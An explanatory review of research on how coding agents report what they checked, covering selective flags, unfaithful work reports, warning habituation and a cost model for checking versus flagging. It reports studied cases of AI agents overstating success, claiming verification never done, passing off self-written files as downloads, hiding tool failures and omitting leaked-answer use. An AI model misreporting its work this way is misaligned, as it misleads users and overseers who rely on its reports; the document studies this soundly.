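In an old joke, a ship's captain writes in the log that the mate was drunk. The next day the mate keeps the log and writes that the captain was sober. The entry is true, but readers assume a log records what is unusual, so they conclude that the captain is usually drunk.

Readers can draw a similar inference from flags. Suppose an agent changes how a search handles empty queries, how it sorts results and how it looks on a phone, and tests none of this. It reports only, "I have not tested the phone layout." A user who expects the agent to flag whatever it left unchecked will conclude that it tested the other two changes. If it had flagged nothing, the user might have wondered whether it had tested anything. One true flag can therefore leave the user with a more definite false belief than silence would. A careful list of exceptions normally implies that everything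 else was checked, though experiments are needed to show how strongly real readers draw this inference.

*Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical study of communication, separates the literal truth of a message from what its receiver comes to believe. One standard it discusses is whether the receiver would have acted differently if fully informed. The agent's sentence, although true, fails this standard if a user releases the new search because only the phone layout seems untested.

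An agent can mislead the user without meaning to. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which classifies ways of manipulating information in conversation, uses "selective withholding" only when a speaker intentionally leaves out part of what is relevant. An agent may instead lose track of what it skipped during a long task. It is then less blameworthy, but the user ends up with the same false belief.

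The simplest remedy is for the agent to say what it checked and that it checked nothing else. "I tested empty queries and nothing else" covers every gap, including any the agent has forgotten. If the agent lists the gaps instead, it should make the list complete or warn that it may not be. For example, "I have not tested the phone layout, and I have not gone back over the log for other gaps" at least keeps the user from assuming that the other changes were tested.

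Liang and colleagues found signs that omissions can do more damage than vague wording. They studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, in small Llama models from 2023 and 2024. After the models had learned from human ratings to please users, paltering was associated with the largest drop in the value of what shoppers chose, 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. Vague wording had no significant effect. These figures come from comparing responses, and a model has more to leave out when the product is poor, so paltering may not account for the whole difference.

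### Flagging too much

An agent can also mislead by claiming too little. If it has run 225 tests and all of them passed, "I have not verified any of this" is false. "This may or may not work, so please check everything" is too vague to be false, but it hides the test results. The user may repeat tests that have already passed or throw away good work, and cannot identify the one gap that matters.

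Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that reported adding a tooltip, a short explanation that pops up on screen, in seven places. In one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only supporting code, and no tooltip appeared. If the agent had corrected its report to "I cannot confirm that the tooltips are in place", it would have removed the error but also withdrawn its accurate claim about the other six. A better correction would have been "The tooltips are in place except on the chart button, where I have added only the supporting code."

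Not every untested claim needs a flag. For example, if an installation command succeeds, the agent does not need to say that it hasn't checked for a file the command normally creates. That flag would raise a doubt that the evidence does not support, and would make the flags on real gaps harder to notice.

When agents admit failure, the admission may be fairly reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports made claims that the record did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. Another 21 admitted failed or partly complete work, and the record contradicted none of them. But this comparison would miss an agent that finishes a job and then writes that it "may need more testing", because nothing in the record contradicts such a vague doubt. To catch that,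 someone has to search the record for results that the agent established but left out of its report.

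## What coding agents check and what they say about it

Estimates of how often agents misreport their work range from about 2% to more than 60%, mostly because studies count different things. Some researchers look for any unsupported claim in ordinary work, some look only for glaring mistakes, and some rig a task to fail and see whether the agent admits it. Nearly all of them measure what agents say about their work, and there is much less evidence on whether agents run the checks available to them.

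### Over a third of reports, about a fifth of claims

The 37% figure comes from ordinary programming work. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and took one report from each session that had a suitable one, for a total of 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports, at least one claim conflicted with the record or went beyond it.

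Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers also tested an automatic detector on most of the reports, and its scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. The average report made about six claims, so if the unfaithful ones had been scattered at random, more than half of the reports would have contained one. They must therefore be concentrated in a minority of reports, and a reader who finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to doubt the others.

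The 37% figure measures how often agents claimed more than they had established, not how often they skipped checks. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, so the figure could fall to zero without agents running any more tests, as long as they stopped overclaiming.

The true rate in this sample may be higher, because the annotators could not settle some claims and may have overlooked others. The sample also does not represent all programming. The programmers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions and publish their code, and sessions may not have been logged if the work was abandoned. The rate could differ for company code, which has its own tools and release procedures.

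### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues sorted false claims into kinds using a separate set of sessions, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
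| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the page still asked for 100 results. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording without ruling out the rest of the audio code. |
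| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health result belonged to an older version. |

When an agent overstates its success, it has often done real work first. In one session, a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the change it described but had never seen it create a table. In 56 of the 339 claims, an agent similarly treated a step it had actually taken as proof of a further result.

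A flag would have been easy to write in that case, because the agent could have seen from its own log that it had not started the server. Flags are harder to write for the two larger groups, in which the agent left out part of the job (110 claims) or promised behaviour in conditions that its code did not handle (71 claims). One agent updated a form, saw the code build and reported that all the changes were in place, but it had missed separate controls on the same page. It did not know about those controls, so it could not have flagged them, but it could have written, "The code builds. I have not opened the page."

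Plain falsehoods about tests and other checks were less common. In 21 claims the agent misreported what a check had found, and in 13 it misreported whether or when it had done something, or what the action had changed. Some of these claims followed a real check. One agent cut a code checker's output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and announced "All clean." The line shows that the checker ran, but the checker can also print it when it finds errors, and a later run found one.

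These shares cover only errors that users noticed. A user who tries a broken feature soon finds out that it doesn't work, but a wrong explanation of an old bug can go unchallenged for months. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones users noticed.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running commands (median 5.6). These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, but they include repairs that the user would have needed even if the agent had reported the gap honestly, so the false report accounts for only part of this time and effort. About 40% of users' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions, although broken software would have annoyed them however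 the agent had reported the problem.

### Why Anthropic's counts are lower

Anthropic looked at 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it was not.

In one of the 41, a user had just launched a change to a live system and asked the model to watch it. After about six minutes the model reported that the release looked healthy and that errors had not changed. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. It had been searching for one type of error while 77,000 errors occurred under other names. Once the problem was obvious, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also repeated another agent's claim that the release had caused an alert, without comparing the times. The alert had gone off three and a half minutes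 before the release.

The model could honestly have said, "I have searched for only one type of error," and the user could then have asked for a wider search. But the user had already asked the model to monitor the release, a wider search would have taken little effort, and errors were accumulating while everyone waited. Admitting the limited search would have met the duty of candour, but the model still would not have done the monitoring.

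One of the 16 is the revenue workflow that the model called "verified end-to-end" without running it. In both cases the model could have done the check that mattered.

These rates are so far below 37% for several reasons. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim in it was unfaithful, such as a wrong total on a to-do list. Anthropic had Claude search the sessions for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would not have caused. A wrong total would often not meet those criteria. The users, tasks and models also differed.

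A model that searches for false claims also misses some. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a report and its log and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It missed about 40% of those that annotators had labelled. With a procedure based on the researchers' list of errors, it missed 13%. Anthropic's search may have overlooked sessions in the same way, though nobody has measured how many.

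### Whether agents check, and what their checks miss

Some agents run tests very consistently. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of tasks in small repositories and hid his own tests from them. The logs for two of the agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, contained every command in a form he could analyse, and these two agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. But the tasks asked for new tests, and the main program file in each repository had only 57 to 123 lines, so testing was expected and quick. The same agents might behave differently with a suite that takes an hour.

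Running the tests did not guarantee a good result. In 11 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 occurred when the repository contained a file of general coding rules. One rule was to require an idempotency key, a label that lets a program recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Codex CLI required this key in places the task had not mentioned and wrote tests that supplied it. The hidden tests failed because they did not supply it.

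The agent truthfully said that its own tests had passed. Saying that it had not run them would have been false, and running them again would have found nothing, because they were based on the agent's own reading of the rules. In each affected repository, the agent's first message said that requests now needed the key, so a user who knew what the task required could have spotted the problem there. Dhuri accepts that the agent's reading was defensible. The 11 steps also come from only four repositories, where later steps kept the choice made in the first. The other three agents had the same rules and made no such claims.

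*AgentSWE*, the test in which coding agents build other agents, found a similar gap on a larger scale. Builders could test their agents on a few example cases before submitting them. In 11 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the builder finished with at least 90 out of 100 on those examples, but the submitted agents averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told a builder to invent more cases and test its agent on them. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, within the normal variation between attempts, and barely changed on another. With only three attempts per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

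Two of Anthropic's tests measure checking more directly. In one, the model had to answer questions that seemed easy but required following a program through several files. Claude Mythos 5 got all but one right. In the other, the user passed on a colleague's slightly wrong example of a command. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 more often ran the command and corrected itself afterwards. Running a command is a good check if a mistake does no harm, but a poor one if the command deletes something. Anthropic calls these toy tests and warns that they are less informative about long sessions, where it expects more failures of this kind.

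A simpler way to measure reporting is to compare an agent's claim of success with the outcome. Yang and colleagues describe a workshop study by Advani that did this with tau2-bench and AppWorld, two task sets with results a program can check. This method would catch a false "Done", even one the agent sincerely based on its own tests. It would miss a false account of a successful task, such as a claim to have run tests that the agent never ran after fixing a bug.

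### When the agent cannot do the work

An agent whose tool is broken has an excuse for not checking, but it still has to say what happened. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools or missing files. In one group of tasks, the model had to answer a question from an attached file that it could not open. In 62.5% of answers on average, the model did not report the problem or reveal where its information had come from. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

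Other tasks required the models to download a document and use it, but provided no download tool. The models failed to report this in 72% of cases. In 22% they wrote their own file and passed it off as the download.

The researchers counted a made-up file as honest if the model gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files and labelled them, which kept its score for fabrication low. The label keeps the user from believing the file is real, but the user still doesn't have the real document they asked for.

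The form of the request greatly affected how often models left failures unreported. Many tasks demanded a multiple-choice letter or another fixed format, which leaves no obvious place for "I could not open the file". When the researchers dropped that demand, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Telling models not to guess and to report problems cut the DeepSeek model's rate from 63.8% to 25% and Kimi K2's from 83.3% to 50%. These experiments used three of the models that had concealed failures the most, so the effects may be smaller in other models.

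These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom invented results in Anthropic's test with missing tools, even though Anthropic built the test from requests that an older Claude model had failed. Its tasks differ too much from those of Guo and colleagues to show how much better the newer models are.

### Summing up work that failed

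One of Anthropic's tests measures only candour, because the model has no chance to do more work. Anthropic gave a model the log of a coding session that had clearly gone wrong, for example because tests were failing, a feature was missing or nobody had approved a design decision. Anthropic then asked the model to summarise what it had done, sometimes adding encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The model failed if it did not volunteer the problems.

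Earlier Claude models failed more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, and Claude Mythos 5 came slightly behind it. The models could not run or fix anything, so a good score shows only that a model will report bad news it has already been given.

Even the high failure rate of the earlier models is weak evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use. Anthropic chose logs in which another model had gone on to mislead the user, because these seemed likely to lead other models to do the same. The model under test was also describing work it had not done itself, in sessions shorter than those in which similar failures occur in practice. Anthropic nevertheless expects the ranking of the models, though not necessarily their failure rates, to carry over to real use.

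Models also leave out things they have been told to disclose. Anthropic gave its models problems to solve inside its own computer systems and made it easy for the answers to leak. Mythos 5 was told to report any leak it saw, but it didn't in around 25% of the sessions in which it saw one. All the models became less likely to mention that they had used leaked answers when the instructions described doing so as cheating. But when asked afterwards, they admitted it in the vast majority of cases. A user who wants to know whether an agent ran the tests may therefore get a better answer by asking than by waiting for the agent to mention it.

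Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an automated audit found the model less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. The card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low.

### How far to trust an admission

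The reader can probably believe an agent that says its work is unfinished. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

Several of the nine were about checks. In four, the builder claimed that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Another builder, Qwen3.6, called its research agent complete and validated, with all citations in order, one round after its feedback showed that no citations matched.

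Chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. If admissions were no more reliable than claims of completion, all nine false reports would be among the 40 claims of completion only about one time in 60. But that calculation treats the reports as independent, which they were not, because the same five models wrote all of them and 19 of the 21 admissions came from one type of task. The sample is also small. Even if 13% of admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in 20.

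The difference plausibly arises because developers and users tend to reward finished work, so a model has more to gain by exaggerating success than by inventing a failure. That explanation would no longer hold if developers began to reward admissions for their own sake, since a model could then earn the reward by expressing doubt about everything.

A user who believes an agent's admission still has to check the rest of its report. If an agent writes that it did not finish the export feature, the user can stop looking for that feature but still has to check the login page that the agent calls complete. Agents may also leave out admissions they should make, even though the ones they do make are reliable. In some *AgentSWE* tasks, builders had to add features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 attempts that produced something to test, the modified agent reported results that its own records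 contradicted in at least one test case. One agent said a change had been applied exactly once when it had not been applied at all.

### Skipped checks that the agent admits to

None of these studies counts how often an agent has a check available, skips it and says so. Yang and colleagues were looking for false claims, so an agent that skipped a test and said so would not raise their 37% figure. The two agents whose commands Dhuri could analyse always ran the tests, so they had none to flag as skipped. Guo and colleagues took the tools away, so their agents had no check to skip. Anthropic's search of internal sessions found easy checks that the model had skipped, but in the examples it describes, the model had also claimed more than it had established. If the model had skipped the same checks and said so, the search might not have found those sessions.

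That number matters a great deal in deciding whether disclosure is enough. If developers train agents to stop making false claims, the agents might learn to write "I have not run the tests" where they used to write "All tests pass". The rate of false claims would then fall, but users would receive just as much untested work as before.

Researchers could look for this in session logs. In sessions where the repository had a working test suite, they would check whether the agent ran it after its last edit and, if not, whether the agent said so in its report. They would have difficulty telling whether the agent could have run the tests. A log may not show that a password was missing or that the suite took three hours, and Yang and colleagues could not rebuild the original working environments from their transcripts. An experiment would avoid that problem, because the researchers could supply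 a test suite they knew worked and vary how long it took to run.

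## How readers respond to warnings and when they become boilerplate

Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work and has checked half of them. Its unchecked work is wrong 20% of the time and its checked work 2% of the time, so ten of the unchecked items are faulty and one of the checked items is. If the agent flags exactly the unchecked items, a user with time to inspect 50 can choose the flagged ones and find ten of the eleven faults.

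Now suppose the agent writes "please verify" on all 100 items. Each looks 11% likely to be wrong, so the user cannot tell where to start. Fifty items picked at random would contain five or six of the faults on average. The agent has warned the user about every faulty item, including the one that the accurate flags missed, but the user will probably find fewer of them.

### When a warning carries information

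A warning helps a reader find bad items only if it appears more often on bad items than on good ones. How much it helps depends on the ratio between the two rates:

odds that an item is bad, given a warning = odds before the warning × (share of bad items with the warning ÷ share of good items with the warning)

In the example, the odds that an item is bad are 11 to 89 before any warning. Accurate flags appear on 10 of the 11 bad items (91%) and 40 of the 89 good ones (45%), so a flag roughly doubles the odds to 1 to 4, which is the 20% risk of unchecked work. "Please verify" appears on every item, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

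A boilerplate disclaimer is a standard warning that appears on every output regardless of what the agent checked, so its ratio is always 1. A newcomer can learn from it that the agent makes mistakes, but it adds nothing after that.

A truthful flag can also become boilerplate. If an agent never runs the tests, "I have not run the tests" is accurate in every report and appears on good and bad work alike. Rewording it would not help. The flag can help readers tell one piece of work from another only if the agent runs the tests at least some of the time.

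Medical disclaimers show that a warning can appear on some answers and not others and still be a poor guide to which answers contain mistakes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so an answer without a disclaimer could still include that advice.

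The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It put the disclaimer on 80.7% of its answers about mental health and on 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. A patient could have used that pattern to spot wrong answers only if the model had been wrong far more often about mental health than about drugs. When models interpreted medical images, they added disclaimers more often to high-risk ones, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. Patients could usefully learn from those disclaimers where a mistake would do the most harm, but not where one is most likely.

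Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that adapts to the seriousness of the case. They did not test how readers respond. If every answer had a disclaimer, patients could learn nothing about a particular answer from its presence, only from its wording.

### Repeated warnings stop registering

People respond less to things they encounter repeatedly. Psychologists call this habituation, and it sets in quickly with computer warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing centres fell sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on these warnings, describes another study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds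 after three exposures.

Some of that drop is harmless, because a person who has already read a message needs less time to recognise it. The drop matters more if people also stop doing what the warning asks. In one experiment, students chose phone apps from an online store over three weeks. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for certain dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had made them pass a quiz on those permissions. The students refused the dangerous apps 87% of the time at the start and 64% at the end. The rate fell to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

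A user who finds "I have not run the tests" near the bottom of every report may likewise stop paying attention to it, though any estimate of how soon would be a guess. The students saw about five warnings a day, and nearly two thirds of those concerned harmless permissions, so they had plenty of practice at clicking through. Warnings that name a different unchecked item each time might hold attention better than a fixed line, since their content changes as well as their appearance.

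Habituation also spreads between messages that look alike. People who have learned to dismiss everyday notifications pay less attention to a security warning that resembles them, even if they have never seen that warning. Many AI products carry a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. If an agent's "I have not checked" looks or sounds like that notice, users may skip both.

Repetition can help at first. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* describes a theory from advertising research that a message becomes more effective over the first few exposures, as people grow familiar with it, and less effective later. New users of an agent may similarly need to see a few flags, and what happens when they ignore one, before they learn what a flag means.

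Putting a disclaimer in a more prominent position may not remedy inattention. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. Position made no statistically significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

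However, those ratings are hard to trust. On average, people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, and people who had seen the banner rated it at 3.26. The first group had no disclaimer to be influenced by, so people must have been answering some other question or just choosing a number near the middle. The study did not record what people looked at or did. It gives no good reason to put flags at the top of a report, but it does not show that position is unimportant.

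### What readers take a hedge to mean

People who read a hedge distinguish degrees of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Small differences between phrases mean little, because all the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "I'm pretty sure" (52%) and "I'm fairly sure" (68%) could reflect just four judgments.

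Readers respond to length as well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. People gave lower estimates when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

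When an agent admits to a gap in the middle of a long, fluent account of its work, the admission should lower the user's confidence, but the rest of the account may raise it again.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that the models' wording left out information the models had. Given a model's ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In the subset of cases where the expressed doubt happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is expected, because when the wording matches the confidence, "I am not sure" appears on wrong answers more often than on right ones.

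Readers also form theories about why a system hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 186 users of a medical search system why it sometimes expressed doubt. Most (102) thought the system had trouble answering the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Five took the hedge as encouragement to check for themselves. A few suspected it was meant to make the system seem thoughtful or to avoid liability.

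Some people even find a warning reassuring. One of Todkar's participants wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. The evidence is a few written comments, and the study gives no figures comparing trust in the passages with and without a disclaimer. A user might likewise decide that an agent honest enough to admit it skipped the tests must be right about everything else.

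### From doubt to a decision

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from the search system, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. They could open its sources or search the web. One group saw answers without hedges. For another group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The second group agreed with the system less often than the first (74.8% of the time against 80.9%) and answered correctly more often (72.8% against 63.9%).

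The researchers placed these hedges at random, so readers could not use them to identify wrong answers. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful. People said they had searched the web for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones, and extra care helps when a system is wrong half the time.

Even an uninformative, boilerplate warning can therefore do some good if people rely on a system far too much and can easily check it. But the experiment took about 20 minutes, which gave people little time to get used to the warning, and extra care would help much less with a system that is rarely wrong.

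People also still accepted many of the system's wrong answers despite the hedges, a problem called overreliance. When the system gave hedged wrong answers, people got only 52.0% of the questions right, compared with 64.7% on the same questions for people with no AI system.

The exact wording of a hedge may matter. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", had smaller effects than personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and the effects of the impersonal hedges were not statistically significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that personal wording works better. Participants who saw the personal hedges were less interested in using the system again than those who saw the impersonal ones. A developer that wants users to come back therefore has a commercial reason to train its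 models to hedge less.

People can get better at judging whether an answer is reliable without making better decisions. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people also had to choose an answer to each multiple-choice question. Wording that matched the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most people lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

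Participants who could search the web did better with hedges, but those who had to rely on their own knowledge did not. The two experiments differed in other ways, but this contrast suggests a flag is more useful to someone who can resolve the doubt. A programmer who reads "I have not run the tests" can run them, while a shop owner who asked an agent to repair the shop's website may not know how.

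Detailed information about uncertainty can even lead people to check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with a model's answers, links and a search box. A control group saw no measure of the model's uncertainty, while the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. People who saw scores for each step clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and they searched the web less. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate.

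The scores for each step may have made people feel they could judge the answer without leaving the page. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated and displayed each kind of uncertainty differently, so they cannot say whether the level of detail or the design caused the change. An agent that adds estimates of how likely its work is to be right alongside each flag could likewise give users a reason to skip the check it did not do.

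Records of ordinary conversations suggest that hedges have only modest effects. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how people replied to 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of replies, the person asked for support or disputed the answer. The ratio of requests for support to plain acceptance was 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty and 23% higher after one that suggested checking something. The researchers adjusted for topic, length and model, but the wording may not have caused these differences, because a model may hedge more on questions where people would have had doubts anyway.

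These records also miss checks that people make outside the chat. Someone who ran the code and found that it worked would count as having accepted the answer. Someone who asked "Are you sure?" would count as checking, even though the reply would come from the same model and a fix the agent had flagged as untested would still be untested.

People's responses to a warning can also depend on how much risk they already see. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found in experiments that fraud warnings slowed people down most when a payment carried a medium risk, and less when the risk was low or high. If users of agents behave similarly, a flag will do little to slow down someone who is already sure the work is fine.

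### Items without a warning gain credibility

Warnings on some items also affect how much people believe the items without them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked people to judge news headlines. One group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a control group saw no warnings. The warnings made people more sceptical of the headlines that carried them. But people in the first group also found the false headlines without warnings more believable than the control group did, apparently because they assumed fact-checkers had looked at those headlines and found nothing wrong.

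The effect went away when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. A missing warning then no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check, because headlines that had passed carried their own label.

An agent that flags only some of its unchecked work can lead users to make the same mistake. In the opening example, suppose the agent flags 25 of the 50 items it did not check. The 75 items without a flag contain six faults, so each is 8% likely to be wrong. A user who assumes the agent checked every unflagged item will estimate that risk at 2%.

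It is less clear that people make this mistake with a model's answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some of the wrong answers carried no hedge. On those questions, people who saw "I'm not sure" on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. They seem to have become warier of all the answers. For people who saw impersonal hedges, the figure was 32.8%, almost the same as with none. Neither group was more easily misled by the unhedged answers, though this analysis was exploratory.

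One possible explanation is that the headlines came from many publishers and outside fact-checkers judged them, while the medical answers all came from one system. Doubt about one answer may lower readers' trust in the system, and so in its other answers. A work report also comes from a single agent, but the agent is in effect its own fact-checker, and readers may expect it to list everything it left unchecked. A warning about one item could therefore make readers trust the other items less, or trust them more if readers assume the agent checked everything it didn't flag.

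### Disclosure can change the adviser

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published an experiment in 2005 in which people estimated the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive recommended higher figures than those who did not disclose it. The people making the estimates discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or they may have felt that, after a fair warning, the other person was responsible for the result.

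Unlike a biased adviser, an agent that hasn't tested its fix earns no money from the user's mistake, and theories about how people excuse themselves may not apply to it. But training could produce a similar pattern if an honest "I have not run the tests" earned a model as much reward as tested work. A company could also respond as the advisers did, by spending less on making its agents check their work once it has put a disclaimer on its product.

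Both possibilities are conjecture. Researchers could study the first by giving agents the same tasks with and without an instruction to flag unchecked work, and comparing how often the agents ran the tests.

### Which flags people act on

None of these experiments put flags in an agent's work reports and recorded what users did next. Most participants answered questions or judged texts for researchers and had little at stake. A user whose website will break if the agent's fix fails may read more carefully, or may be in more of a hurry. The experiments therefore provide only tentative evidence about flags in work reports.

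The strongest case is for using flags sparingly, because a flag that appears only where a check is missing can direct users to the riskier work, and they are less likely to get used to it. If most reports need a flag, the agent should do more of the checks itself, because users will pay less attention to a line that appears in every report, however well the agent words it.

Listing the completed checks beside the missing ones should also help. In the headline experiment, labelling verified headlines removed the false impression that unlabelled ones had passed a check.

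A flag should also make the missing check easy to do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people clicked on an AI system's sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the evidence in the same window. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right and however certain it was. They used the evidence less when the system also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak.

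An agent could similarly put the test output next to "The tests pass", and the command that runs the tests next to "I have not run the tests". The user then wouldn't have to search a log or work out which tests apply. The benefit could be smaller for agents' work, because Warren and colleagues relied on what people said they found useful, and because reading two short documents is easier than interpreting a failed test.

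The evidence on wording and position is weaker. "I have not run the tests" is closer to the personal hedges that changed people's answers than to "It's not clear", but it is uncertain whether the personal form works better. Todkar's study does not settle how a warning's position affects readers.

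## When the agent should check and when a flag is enough

An agent that has finished a piece of work can check it, or flag it as unchecked and leave the user to decide what to do. The better choice depends mainly on how much effort the check takes, how much harm a fault would do and how likely the user is to act on the flag. A short calculation combines these three factors.

### Comparing the two costs

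The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the work is wrong.
- L is the loss if a fault goes unnoticed.
- d is the chance that a check catches a fault.
- a is what it costs the agent to check.
- u is what it costs the user to check.
- q is the chance that the user heeds the flag and checks.

If the agent flags the work, the user checks it with probability q and spends u doing so, or qu on average. A fault gets through unless the user checks and catches it, so the expected loss is pL(1 − qd). If the agent checks the work instead, it spends a, and a fault gets through only if the check misses it.

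cost of flagging = qu + pL(1 − qd)

cost of checking = a + pL(1 − d)

Checking is better when its total is lower. Subtracting pL(1 − d) from both totals leaves this rule:

check if a < qu + pLd(1 − q)

The term qu is the effort the agent saves the user. The other term is the loss from faults that a check would have caught but the user missed by ignoring the flag.

Suppose the work has a 20% chance of being wrong, an unnoticed fault would cost $500, and a check catches 90% of faults. The user checks the work after 40% of flags, and each check takes $10 worth of time. The right-hand side, which is the most the agent should spend on its own check, is then $4 + $54 = $58. An agent that can run the tests for $0.50 should run them. If it can only check the new code by retraining a machine-learning model for $300, it should flag the work instead. But if an unnoticed fault would cost $50,000, the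 limit rises to $5,404 and the agent should retrain the model.

| Available check | Loss from an unnoticed fault | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 test run | $500 | $68 | $10.50 |
| $300 training run | $500 | $68 | $310 |
| $300 training run | $50,000 | $6,404 | $1,300 |

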